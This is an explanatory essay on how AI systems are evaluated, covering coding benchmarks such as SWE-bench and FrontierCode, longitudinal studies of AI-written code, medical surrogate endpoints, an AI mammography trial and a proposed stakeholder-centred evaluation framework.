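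A change can pass both kinds of test and still be bad. Suppose an AI writes a login page that pastes whatever the user types into a database command. The page works for every ordinary name in the tests, but an attacker can type a command instead of a name. Or suppose the AI duplicates a function the project already has. Both copies work today, but a developer who later fixes a bug in one may not know about the other.

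### Security of generated code

Kraishan (2026) reports in *Not All Agents Are Equal* that Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, wrote in security-relevant scenarios. Most programming tasks offer fewer chances for a security mistake, so the figure is not an estimate for AI-written code in general.

Kraishan's own study covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, most written by five AI agents and the rest by people. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject. Kraishan searched the code added in 8,933 of these pull requests for patterns that often indicate a security flaw, such as a password written into the program. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Among the agents, the rate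 ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were also far longer and so had more code that could match.

Unlike Kraishan, Xia and Miller (2026) found in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* that agents introduced more security weaknesses than people did, and more outside software components with known vulnerabilities. They followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and scanned the affected files before and after each change. Kraishan's search covered only eight types of flaw and did not check outside components, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither study shows how many of the flaws an attacker could exploit. The studies show that the old 40% figure is a poor guide to what agents now add to real projects, but they do not show that agents are safer than people.

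### When maintainers review the changes

METR (2026) tested whether changes that pass SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the projects they were written for. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the automated tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests were too strict.

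The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections must reflect inconsistent judgement or shifting standards. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68.

Before this adjustment, the models' average success rate was 35 percentage points lower based on maintainers' decisions than on test results. After it, the gap was 24 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI's attempts passed the tests, but only about 23% also satisfied a maintainer, or 33% after the adjustment.

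Maintainers often objected to the code's style or said it didn't follow the project's conventions. Other changes broke something elsewhere in the project or did not fix the issue, even though they had passed the tests. METR had told the maintainers not to mark changes down for lacking new tests, so the review was more lenient than a real one.

The review was harsher in another respect, because each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the change. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. It also found hints that the gap was widening over time, but these largely disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when released.

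An earlier, smaller METR study from 2025 had pointed to the same problem. METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks, most of which needed much larger changes than those in the later study. The average human solution changed over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified also rejects some correct code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Software engineers had audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. Other problems' tests checked for fixes to bugs that the descriptions left out.

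This means at least about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, were flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. METR's maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only 1 of 27 problems, but METR was checking particular changes, while OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution.

The other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers, since the problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning for one of these included a setting that the tests required but the description left out, along with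 the correct later version of the software that had introduced the setting.

A rising score could therefore mean a model was better at programming or remembered more of the answers. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less evidence of memorised solutions. But new problems can still have flawed tests. OpenAI has pointed out that tests taken from a merged change can be too strict, because developers write them to check that change and not every valid solution.

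### FrontierCode and the decision to merge

FrontierCode tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the original version, built by the coding company Cognition. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed the criteria a good change should meet. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker, such as working correctly or leaving unrelated files alone. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

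Automated tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. The benchmark also runs the AI's own tests against the original code, where they should fail. A test that passes both before and after a fix hasn't detected the bug.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a bug report mentions only one of two places where a bug occurs, a good change fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

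That figure combines the share of changes that pass every blocker with the points those changes earn, so it is not the share a maintainer would merge. If 60 of 100 changes pass every blocker and those 60 earn 82% of the available points on average, the overall score is 49.2%. No change can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts must have passed every blocker, and probably more did.

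FrontierCode covers much of what SWE-bench omits, but its score is still a proxy. Maintainers wrote the criteria in advance and do not review each change, so grading could miss a fault nobody anticipated. The AI also doesn't get to respond to a reviewer's comments. A perfect score doesn't equate to human performance, since in 80% of the version 2.0 tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found overlooked problems in the original. Grading ends with the decision to merge, so the score doesn't measure how much work the code will cause a year later.

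Cognition also sells coding agents and scores its own models on the benchmark. It keeps the tasks private, which reduces the risk that models will memorise them but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info".

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that the company built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3. On Cognition's own benchmark, SWE-2's score fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, and Kimi K3's fell just as sharply, from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 led by about 6 points on both versions, so Cognition's training seems to have produced an improvement that carried over to the new tasks, rather than just tuning the model to the old ones.

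### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Finding out how code affects later work requires following projects over time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor whose AI can change many files at once. Some developers store a file of instructions for Cursor alongside their code, and the researchers treated the first appearance of such a file as the date of adoption. Most of these dates fell between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers matched the projects by programming language, age and recent activity with 1,380 others that showed no sign of using Cursor.

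The study then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences and found that they had followed similar trends before adoption. Both groups may have used other AI tools, so the study estimates what Cursor added to ordinary practice, not the effect of AI as a whole.

In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had disappeared. Over the whole period after adoption, they added 29% more lines on average, but the number of commits (saved sets of changes) did not rise significantly.

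The effects on quality outlasted the gain in speed. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, and complexity, measured by how hard the code's structure is to follow, rose by 42%. An evaluation that stopped after a month would have recorded the enormous gain in speed but not the lasting increase in complexity.

Much of the increase in warnings came from the projects having more code. In a separate analysis that controlled for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%.

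That analysis also estimated how complexity affected later speed. With other factors held constant, it implies that

lines added next month are proportional to complexity^(−0.718)

Doubling a project's complexity would therefore reduce the lines added by 39%, since 2^(−0.718) is about 0.61. The paper's text gives 64.5%, which doesn't follow from its coefficient. A 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%.

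This effect is substantial, but too small to explain why the whole gain vanished. In the same model, complexity would have to rise more than fourfold to cancel out Cursor's direct effect on speed. He and colleagues think many developers were enthusiastic at first, became frustrated when the AI struggled with harder work, and then used it less. Projects added code faster in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions, but developers may be more likely to edit those instructions in months when they are programming a lot anyway.

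### Studies of newer agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) also compared projects that adopted autonomous agents with matched projects that did not. Large early gains in speed appeared only where the agent was the project's first visible AI tool. Warnings rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 39%, and both stayed higher even where the gain in speed faded.

Kraishan's results are more favourable to the agents. Within 90 days of merging, projects had reversed 11.5% of the changes made by humans, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. The other three agents' rates were close to the human rate. Codex may have done well partly because people gave it easier work.

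Kraishan also measured upkeep by counting later commits to each change's most-edited file and dividing by the number of lines in the whole change. Claude Code's median score was 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. Most of this apparent advantage probably comes from the division, because Claude Code's typical change was nearly ten times as long (495 lines, compared with 52).

Xia and Miller instead tracked individual lines of code and classified the later commits that changed or removed them. Agents' code needed about as much maintenance as people's, but the rate of corrective work, such as fixing bugs, was 46% higher. For example, if developers made 100 later edits to each kind of code, 20 of the edits to people's code and 29 of the edits to agents' code might be corrections, a difference that counting all edits together would miss.

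| Study | Period | Speed | Later quality or upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to August 2025 | Gain gone after two months | Warnings up 30%, complexity up 42% |
| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* | Published January 2026 | Large early gain only if the agent was the first AI tool | Warnings up 18%, complexity up 39% |
| Kraishan | December 2024 to July 2025, plus 90 days of follow-up | Not measured | Reversals from 6.1% to 14.5%, against 11.5% for people |
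| Xia and Miller | May 2025 to May 2026 | Not measured | Similar total upkeep, 46% higher rate of corrections |

The newer studies therefore don't overturn the finding about complexity, but they suggest that AI-written code doesn't always take more work to maintain. The amount of work seems to depend heavily on the project. Xia and Miller found that the maintenance burden of agents' code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points in the share of changes a project merged without review. Skipping review may let more faults through, but projects that skip it may also be careless in other ways.

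### Whether better models will repair the code

Defenders of fast AI-written code can reply that future models will clean it up quickly. Suppose an AI saves a company 10 hours on a feature but causes 15 extra hours of repairs over the next two years, a net loss of 5 hours. If a better model makes the repairs three times as fast, they take 5 hours and the company comes out 5 hours ahead.

There is some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that the payments company Stripe used Claude Fable 5 to migrate 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team over two months by hand. High complexity may also matter less if AI does the maintenance. He et al. point out that complexity measures were designed for code written by people, and may give poor scores to code that a machine can check easily. Their data also come from tools that are now far out of date, and a better model might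 write less troublesome code.

But a migration is a job someone has already identified. A person or a model has to find a hidden bug before repairing it, and the best models still get only about half marks on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests for some of the thoroughness this takes. People also still do some of the repairs. Xia and Miller found that when agents wrote a larger share of a project's code one month, corrective work rose the next month, including work by human developers. If those developers have lost some of their debugging skill by relying on AI, the repairs will take them longer.

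The timing of the repair matters too. A company might sensibly leave a confusing function alone until a better model can fix it, because the function does little harm in the meantime. But if the login page lets an attacker steal customers' records in its second week, fixing the page a year later won't undo the theft.

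## When an early measure can stand in for a later outcome

Evaluators often can't wait for the outcome they care about. If a company spends two years measuring how an AI coding tool affects its maintenance costs, the tool will be obsolete by the time it has the results, and a school can't put off choosing an AI tutor until its pupils have jobs. Evaluators can instead use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a later outcome. Medical researchers have done this for decades, for example by judging a cancer drug on whether it shrinks tumours. They have also learned that a surrogate can be closely correlated with an outcome and still lead them to the wrong conclusion about a treatment.

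### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. The researchers first gave patients the drugs and used a portable monitor to check whether the extra beats became rarer. They then randomly assigned the patients whose extra beats had become rarer, about three-quarters of the total, to keep taking a drug or switch to a placebo. The drugs had therefore improved the surrogate measure, the frequency of extra beats, in every patient compared.

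NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the results for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths.

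Extra heartbeats did predict death, but that correlation came from comparing patients whose hearts were in different condition. The beats may mostly have been a sign of damage, which removing them would not repair. That would explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why they raised the death rate. They must also have affected the heart in some other way, and cardiologists now recognise that such drugs can trigger dangerous rhythms themselves.

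### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year CAST's first results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to replace an outcome. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a test for any effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome as well. Researchers usually turn this into four conditions. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* used them to check whether relapses in the first year of treatment for multiple sclerosis could stand in for disability at two years. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome, the conditions are:

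- The treatment affects the outcome: P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y)
- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S)
- The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment adds no further information about the outcome: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

The last condition, which is the hardest to meet, means that if two pupils have the same early score, knowing that one of them used an AI tutor doesn't help predict which will do better later. This condition failed in CAST, because patients on the drugs died more often than you would have predicted from the suppression of their irregular heartbeats.

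*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) points out that a treatment can violate the condition even if it affects the outcome only through the surrogate, because an unmeasured factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose motivated pupils do better on both a quiz and a later exam, and a tutor raises any pupil's quiz score by 10 points. A pupil who scores 70 with the tutor would have scored 60 without one, and is probably less motivated than a pupil who scores 70 alone. The tutored pupil will tend to do worse on the exam, although the tutor did no harm. A school that treated the two scores as equivalent would therefore overestimate how much the tutor improves exam results.

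Few surrogates can meet this standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Checking the last condition requires the later outcomes of people who had the treatment, so researchers can check it only after the wait they hoped to avoid. They usually check whether the treatment's effect stops being statistically significant after they adjust for the surrogate, but a small study can pass this test just because its estimates are noisy.

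### The arithmetic of the surrogate paradox

Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. Suppose an AI tutor raises scores on an end-of-topic quiz by 10 points, and each quiz point adds 0.5 points to an exam a year later. Pupils with the tutor also stop working through problems alone, which costs them 8 points on the exam but doesn't show up on the quiz. Then

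effect predicted from the quiz = 10 × 0.5 = +5

true effect = (10 × 0.5) − 8 = −3

A stronger correlation wouldn't help. Suppose every pupil's exam score is exactly 20 + 0.5 × quiz score, minus 8 for those with the tutor. If the tutor raises a pupil's quiz score from 60 to 70, the pupil's exam score falls from 50 to 47. Within each group, the quiz predicts the exam perfectly, so a school that looked at its records from before the tutor would conclude that the quiz was an ideal surrogate.

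The paradox can also occur without a separate path, if the people whose scores rise are not the people for whom the score matters most. Suppose 90 of 100 pupils gain 12 quiz points each, and each point raises their exam score by 0.1 points. The other 10 lose 8 quiz points each, and each lost point lowers their exam score by 2 points. The average quiz score rises by 10 points, but the average exam score falls by about half a point.

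In the first example, the tutor does harm overall only if the separate path lowers exam scores by more than 5 points. An evaluator who can't measure that path can at least ask whether a loss of that size is plausible. It probably isn't for a tool that only corrects spelling. For a chatbot that gives complete solutions, the trial in Turkish schools is good reason to worry.

### Combining several early measures

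Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose a way to combine several early measures. It uses an experiment that records who got the treatment and everyone's early measures, but ends before the later outcome, and a set of older records that contain the same early measures and the later outcome, but not the treatment. Researchers use the older records to build a formula that predicts the later outcome from the early measures. They apply it to everyone in the experiment to get each person's predicted outcome, called the surrogate index, and then compare the average index in the treated and untreated groups.

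In the simplest version, the estimated effect is the effect on each early measure multiplied by that measure's weight in the older records, all added together. Suppose an AI tutor raises maths scores by 6 points and lowers reading scores by 4. In past records, each maths point goes with a 0.3-point higher chance of finishing school, in percentage points, and each reading point with a 0.5-point higher chance. The estimated effect on finishing school is

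(6 × 0.3) − (4 × 0.5) = −0.2 percentage points

Without the weights, an evaluator might have decided that the larger gain in maths outweighed the loss in reading.

The method depends on three assumptions, and a new AI system can undermine each. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, nothing that affects their results also influences who gets the treatment. Random assignment ensures this regardless of how the AI works. But if teachers choose whether to adopt a new AI tutor, the most enthusiastic may adopt it first, and their pupils might have done better without it too.

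Surrogacy is Prentice's last condition, applied to all the early measures together. Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how it can fail. When advertisements are informative, people who click on them are often interested in the product, so clicks predict sales. Clickbait raises clicks without making anyone more interested, so an index based on clicks would predict sales that never happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error, because people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

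Comparability means that people with the same early measures and background have the same later outcomes on average in both datasets. Long-term records start years ago, so they usually describe people who worked without the new AI system. A pupil who got 80% for homework ten years ago probably understood the material, but a pupil who gets 80% with a chatbot may not. Comparability is even less likely if developers use the early measure as a target, because of Goodhart's law.

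Evaluators can't detect these failures from the data, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the later outcome. They can guard against them by measuring the new path to the outcome. If the tutor in the earlier example cuts solo practice by 4 hours, and each hour is worth 2 exam points, an index that includes practice gives the right answer, 5 − 8 = −3. This works only if someone suspects that solo practice matters and the older records include it.

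Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which had nine years of results. They hid the later results and tried to predict them from the early ones, using records of 13,725 people at three other Californian sites. The programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

| Early data used | Assuming the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
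|---|---|---|
| 3 months | +4.9 points | +1.1 points |
| 18 months | +11.7 points | +6.1 points |
| 3 years | +10.8 points | +6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so assuming it would last nearly doubled the estimate at 18 months. The index did much better because the records from the other sites showed how weakly early employment predicted employment years later.

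This was an easier test than most AI evaluations would face. The outcome was average employment over nine years, and the early measures included employment in the first 18 months, so the early measures covered a sixth of the outcome period. An early quiz score is not part of a pupil's later income. The researchers also needed the full nine years of data to learn that 18 months was enough and three months was not. Without the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

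Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) develops a statistical method for checking an index by comparing effects on it with effects on the real outcome across many trials. An index that passes is a reasonable guide to another programme of the same kind, but results from conventional tutoring would be much weaker evidence about a chatbot that writes pupils' essays.

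### How Google measured what users learned

Somit Gupta and colleagues, quoted by Athey and colleagues, wrote in 2019 that most experiments in the technology industry run for two weeks or less. Google's search advertising team ran longer ones because its short tests were misleading. People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which the team called ads blindness, and people who see good ones learn to pay more attention.

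Suppose, as an invented example, that Google shows 20% more advertisements and clicks at first rise by 20%. If people then gradually become 25% less likely to click on each advertisement, total clicks end up 10% below their original level (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90). A two-week test would show an increase in clicks because it would end before most of the decline.

Running the same test for longer doesn't solve the problem by itself. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that changes in users' habits were often much smaller than the direct effect of showing different advertisements, and that this direct effect shifted with the seasons and other software updates. They therefore added a "post-period". After one group had seen the new advertisements and another the old ones for months, Google showed both groups the same thing. Any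 remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what users had learned.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so the team added a second experiment. Each day, Google showed the new advertisements to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old ones, and compared them with people who had been seeing the new ones all along. Both groups saw the same advertisements that day and differed only in past exposure, so the team could track how habits changed. Clicking behaviour changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

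These studies usually took about three months. Google found strong effects on phones and cut the number of advertisements there by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They also used the results to build a surrogate, a model that predicted users' long-term reaction from the quality of the advertisements. They had few data points for the model because each one required a months-long experiment. It worked for a fairly wide range of changes to which advertisements appeared, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

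A chatbot developer could use the same design, giving two groups different versions for three months, then giving both the same version and checking whether they use it differently. But Google was measuring people's willingness to click, and someone who clicks less because they have learned to ignore bad advertisements may be better off. To learn about loneliness or skill, the developer would have to measure those directly once both groups had the same version.

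### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how much more researchers can learn by measuring outcomes over a longer period. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

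*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI. If the evaluation had stopped at these early results, AI would have looked like a clear success.

But finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Some grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and women diagnosed with them may be treated unnecessarily, a problem called overdiagnosis. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* (Farber, Houssami and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection rose from 4.86 to 6.11 cancers per 1,000 screens when screening programmes in New South Wales replaced film with digital images. Diagnoses between screenings also rose, from 2.56 to 2.84 per 1,000, though they should have fallen if the extra cancers were dangerous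 ones that film had missed. Because the study compared different periods, other changes may have contributed, but the results suggest that many of the extra cancers were harmless.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. They are a better outcome measure than detection because they are usually found through symptoms, so they matter to the women who have them, and because a programme can't reduce them by finding harmless tumours. The Swedish researchers made them the trial's main outcome and followed the women for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

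| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so with AI it was 338 / (338 + 82). It uses the two-year follow-up, but overdiagnosis can still inflate it. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity would have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers.

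Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. The other 65 may include overdiagnosis, chance differences between the groups, and cancers that would otherwise have surfaced more than two years later, which could be beneficial to find early. It is reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because if AI found cancers early, fewer should turn up in that group next time.

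Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. At the same rates, the trial would have needed more than five times as many women for the difference to be statistically significant. ecancer nevertheless reports that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. That is enough for a hospital that wants to save radiologists' time without making screening much worse, but not for one that wants to claim fewer missed cancers.

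Interval cancers are also a surrogate, since the main purpose of screening is to prevent deaths. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, calls them "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". *Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark* offers some support, noting that in the original randomised trials of mammography, a low rate of interval cancers was one of several predictors of a later fall in deaths. But a high detection rate was another, and the Australian experience shows how it can mislead. According to *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, few studies report deaths from interval cancers separately.

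Researchers have more data on late-stage cancers, a related surrogate. Across 13 breast-screening trials, *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Brentnall, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.79 between screening's effects on late-stage cancer and on deaths. The correlation makes late-stage cancer useful for judging which programmes work better, but it doesn't show how many lives they save. *Cancer screening metrics* (2024), from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, explains that screening reduced breast cancer deaths much less than it reduced late-stage cancers. If the same is true of interval cancers, even a real 12% reduction in them would mean a much smaller fall in deaths.

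A British trial gives another reason for caution. It found no significant difference in breast cancer deaths between women screened every year and women screened every three years, although yearly screening should catch many cancers that would otherwise appear between appointments. Van Ravesteyn, Heijnsdijk and colleagues (2011) simulated the trial in *Prediction of higher mortality reduction for the UK Breast Screening Frequency Trial* and predicted 17% fewer deaths with yearly screening. Their model also produced a larger difference in tumour size than the trial had observed, so it was already wrong about a measure taken well before deaths were counted.

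AI could also change the link between interval cancers and deaths, which researchers established in programmes where people read every image unaided. If AI mainly caught slow-growing tumours that radiologists miss, interval cancers could fall with little effect on deaths. The Swedish counts suggest otherwise, since the AI group had 43 interval cancers of more aggressive types and the other group had 59, though the researchers present these figures as descriptive. The trial can't show what happens if radiologists become worse at reading mammograms after years of relying on AI. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and most had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI.

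## Evaluation designs meant to prevent both failures

When the Swedish researchers designed their mammography trial, they decided which outcome mattered most, what to compare it with and how long to wait. Organisations that buy AI systems can make the same decisions before a rollout. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a procedure for making them, called Stakeholder-Centered Utility Evaluation, or SCU-GenEval. They illustrate it with an invented company and report no results from a real one.

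### Four stages and a coding assistant

In the paper's example, a company is deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant called DevAssist. The vendor reports a pass@k score of 89% and says engineers complete their tasks 32% faster. A company that looked only at these numbers would go ahead.

SCU-GenEval starts with the people affected and their goals. DevAssist has five such groups: senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who use the company's software. The last group never uses DevAssist but is affected by the code it writes. The vendor lumps everyone together as "the developer" in its figures.

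The company then turns each goal into a construct, meaning the quality it wants to improve, and picks indicators to measure that quality. For DevAssist, the constructs are engineering speed, skill, security, collaboration and users' trust. Pass@k doesn't directly measure any of them. At this stage, evaluators must justify their proxies. The developers of the American health-care algorithm, for instance, would have had to explain why cost was a good measure of illness.

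Next, the company works out how using the AI might change these qualities over time. Junior engineers may lose practice, and anyone may start accepting suggestions without checking them. For each mechanism, the company has to make a prediction that could turn out to be false. For example, if DevAssist does the debugging, juniors who use it should gradually fall behind other juniors when they debug alone. The company can then use the prediction to decide what to test and roughly when.

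Mondal and Bhardwaj describe five protocols for the final stage, measurement. They apply these protocols to the planned DevAssist rollout and, in retrospect, to the Epic Sepsis Model.

| Protocol | DevAssist | Epic Sepsis Model |
|---|---|---|
| Condition comparison | Compare engineers alone, the AI alone and both together | Check whether alerts found patients who were not already getting antibiotics |
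| Longitudinal tracking | Test whether juniors' early speed hides a later loss of skill | Follow the model's usefulness over the years |
| Subgroup disaggregation | Report seniors, juniors and security review separately | Report wards, hospitals and workflows separately |
| Mechanism verification | Search logs for engineers following bad suggestions | Use alert times and overrides to see whether staff ignored alerts |
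| Auditability | Record each suggestion, the engineer's response and the result | Let outsiders recalculate results from the same definitions and thresholds |

The result is a "utility profile". DevAssist scores +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. Mondal and Bhardwaj use these hypothetical figures only to show what a profile would look like. If the 5,000 engineers included 3,000 seniors, 1,500 juniors and 500 security reviewers, the average would be +0.1, and the company might go ahead without noticing that two of the groups were worse off.

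The protocols are harder to apply in retrospect than the table suggests. Hospital logs can show that a nurse dismissed an alert, but not what she would have done without it. The 2021 validation at Michigan had records of ordinary care because staff had received no alerts about the patients it covered. A hospital that has shown alerts to everyone for years has no such recent records.

### What the utility formula measures

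Mondal and Bhardwaj define the utility of an AI system to a person as

U = C_after − C_before

where C is the person's capability. C is a list of indicators, such as decision quality, retention and safety, so U is a list too. To choose between systems, a company can give each indicator a weight and add up the results. Mondal and Bhardwaj treat this as a reporting step and warn that it can conceal harm.

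The DevAssist figures are weighted sums of this kind, so even their signs can depend on the weights. Suppose junior engineers gain 0.6 in speed and lose 0.6 in unassisted skill. Their total is −0.3 if speed gets a quarter of the weight and +0.3 if it gets three quarters. A company therefore needs to publish the separate indicators as well as the sum.

More seriously, Mondal and Bhardwaj call utility a counterfactual change, but neither of the two choices they allow for C_before in the formula is the counterfactual.

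The formula for lasting change subtracts the person's score before using the AI from their later score without it. In the tutor example from the beginning, the pupil scored 50 before getting the tutor and 55 alone a month later, so the formula gives +5. But comparable pupils without the tutor reached 62, so the tutor's causal effect was −7. The formula shows a benefit instead of a harm because it includes what the pupil learned from ordinary lessons. The framework is supposed to prevent this kind of misattributed gain.

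The formula measures immediate help as a person's score with the tool minus their score without it on the same later date. Suppose a pupil who has been using a tutor scores 55 alone on that date and could have scored 80 with the tutor. The formula gives 80 − 55 = +25. But the pupil would have scored 62 alone if they had never used the tutor, so having it left them only 18 points better off that day. The formula counts the 7 points of learning they lost as help from the tutor, which means a tool scores higher the more it weakens its users' unassisted performance.

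The repair is to compare people who got the AI with similar people who did not, at the same later date:

U(t) = C(t) for the group given the AI − C(t) for the group without it

Random assignment is the most reliable way to make the groups similar. If both groups take the test without the tutor, the formula measures the effect on skill (55 − 62 = −7). If the first group keeps the tutor during the test, it measures the combined effect (80 − 62 = +18), which is 25 points of help minus the 7-point loss of learning. A school whose pupils sit their exams alone needs to know the effect on skill, while an employer whose staff will always have the tool may care more about the combined effect.

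The company could make this repair by combining two SCU-GenEval protocols, one that includes people working alone and another that tests people over time. It would have to keep some engineers without DevAssist for the whole study. That may be difficult, as METR learned when developers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI.

### Three instruments for cutting the cost

Doing all this for every AI product would be slow and expensive, so Mondal and Bhardwaj add three instruments to make it practical. One is a deployment protocol, a machine-readable plan that the company registers before the rollout. It lists the groups, indicators, expected mechanisms, comparisons and timetable. If the results disappoint, the company can't switch to a more flattering metric without outsiders noticing. Mondal and Bhardwaj also want companies to contribute their results to a shared public database.

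Another instrument is the simulated user, a program that imitates a particular kind of person, such as a junior developer under deadline pressure. In the DevAssist example, nine days of simulation predict a 23% drop in juniors' unassisted skill, which a study of real engineers might take a year to find. Evaluators can also use persona-specific metrics, which are easy to calculate and cover only cases relevant to one group. A metric for junior engineers reveals DevAssist's problem three model versions before pass@k does. These figures are also hypothetical.

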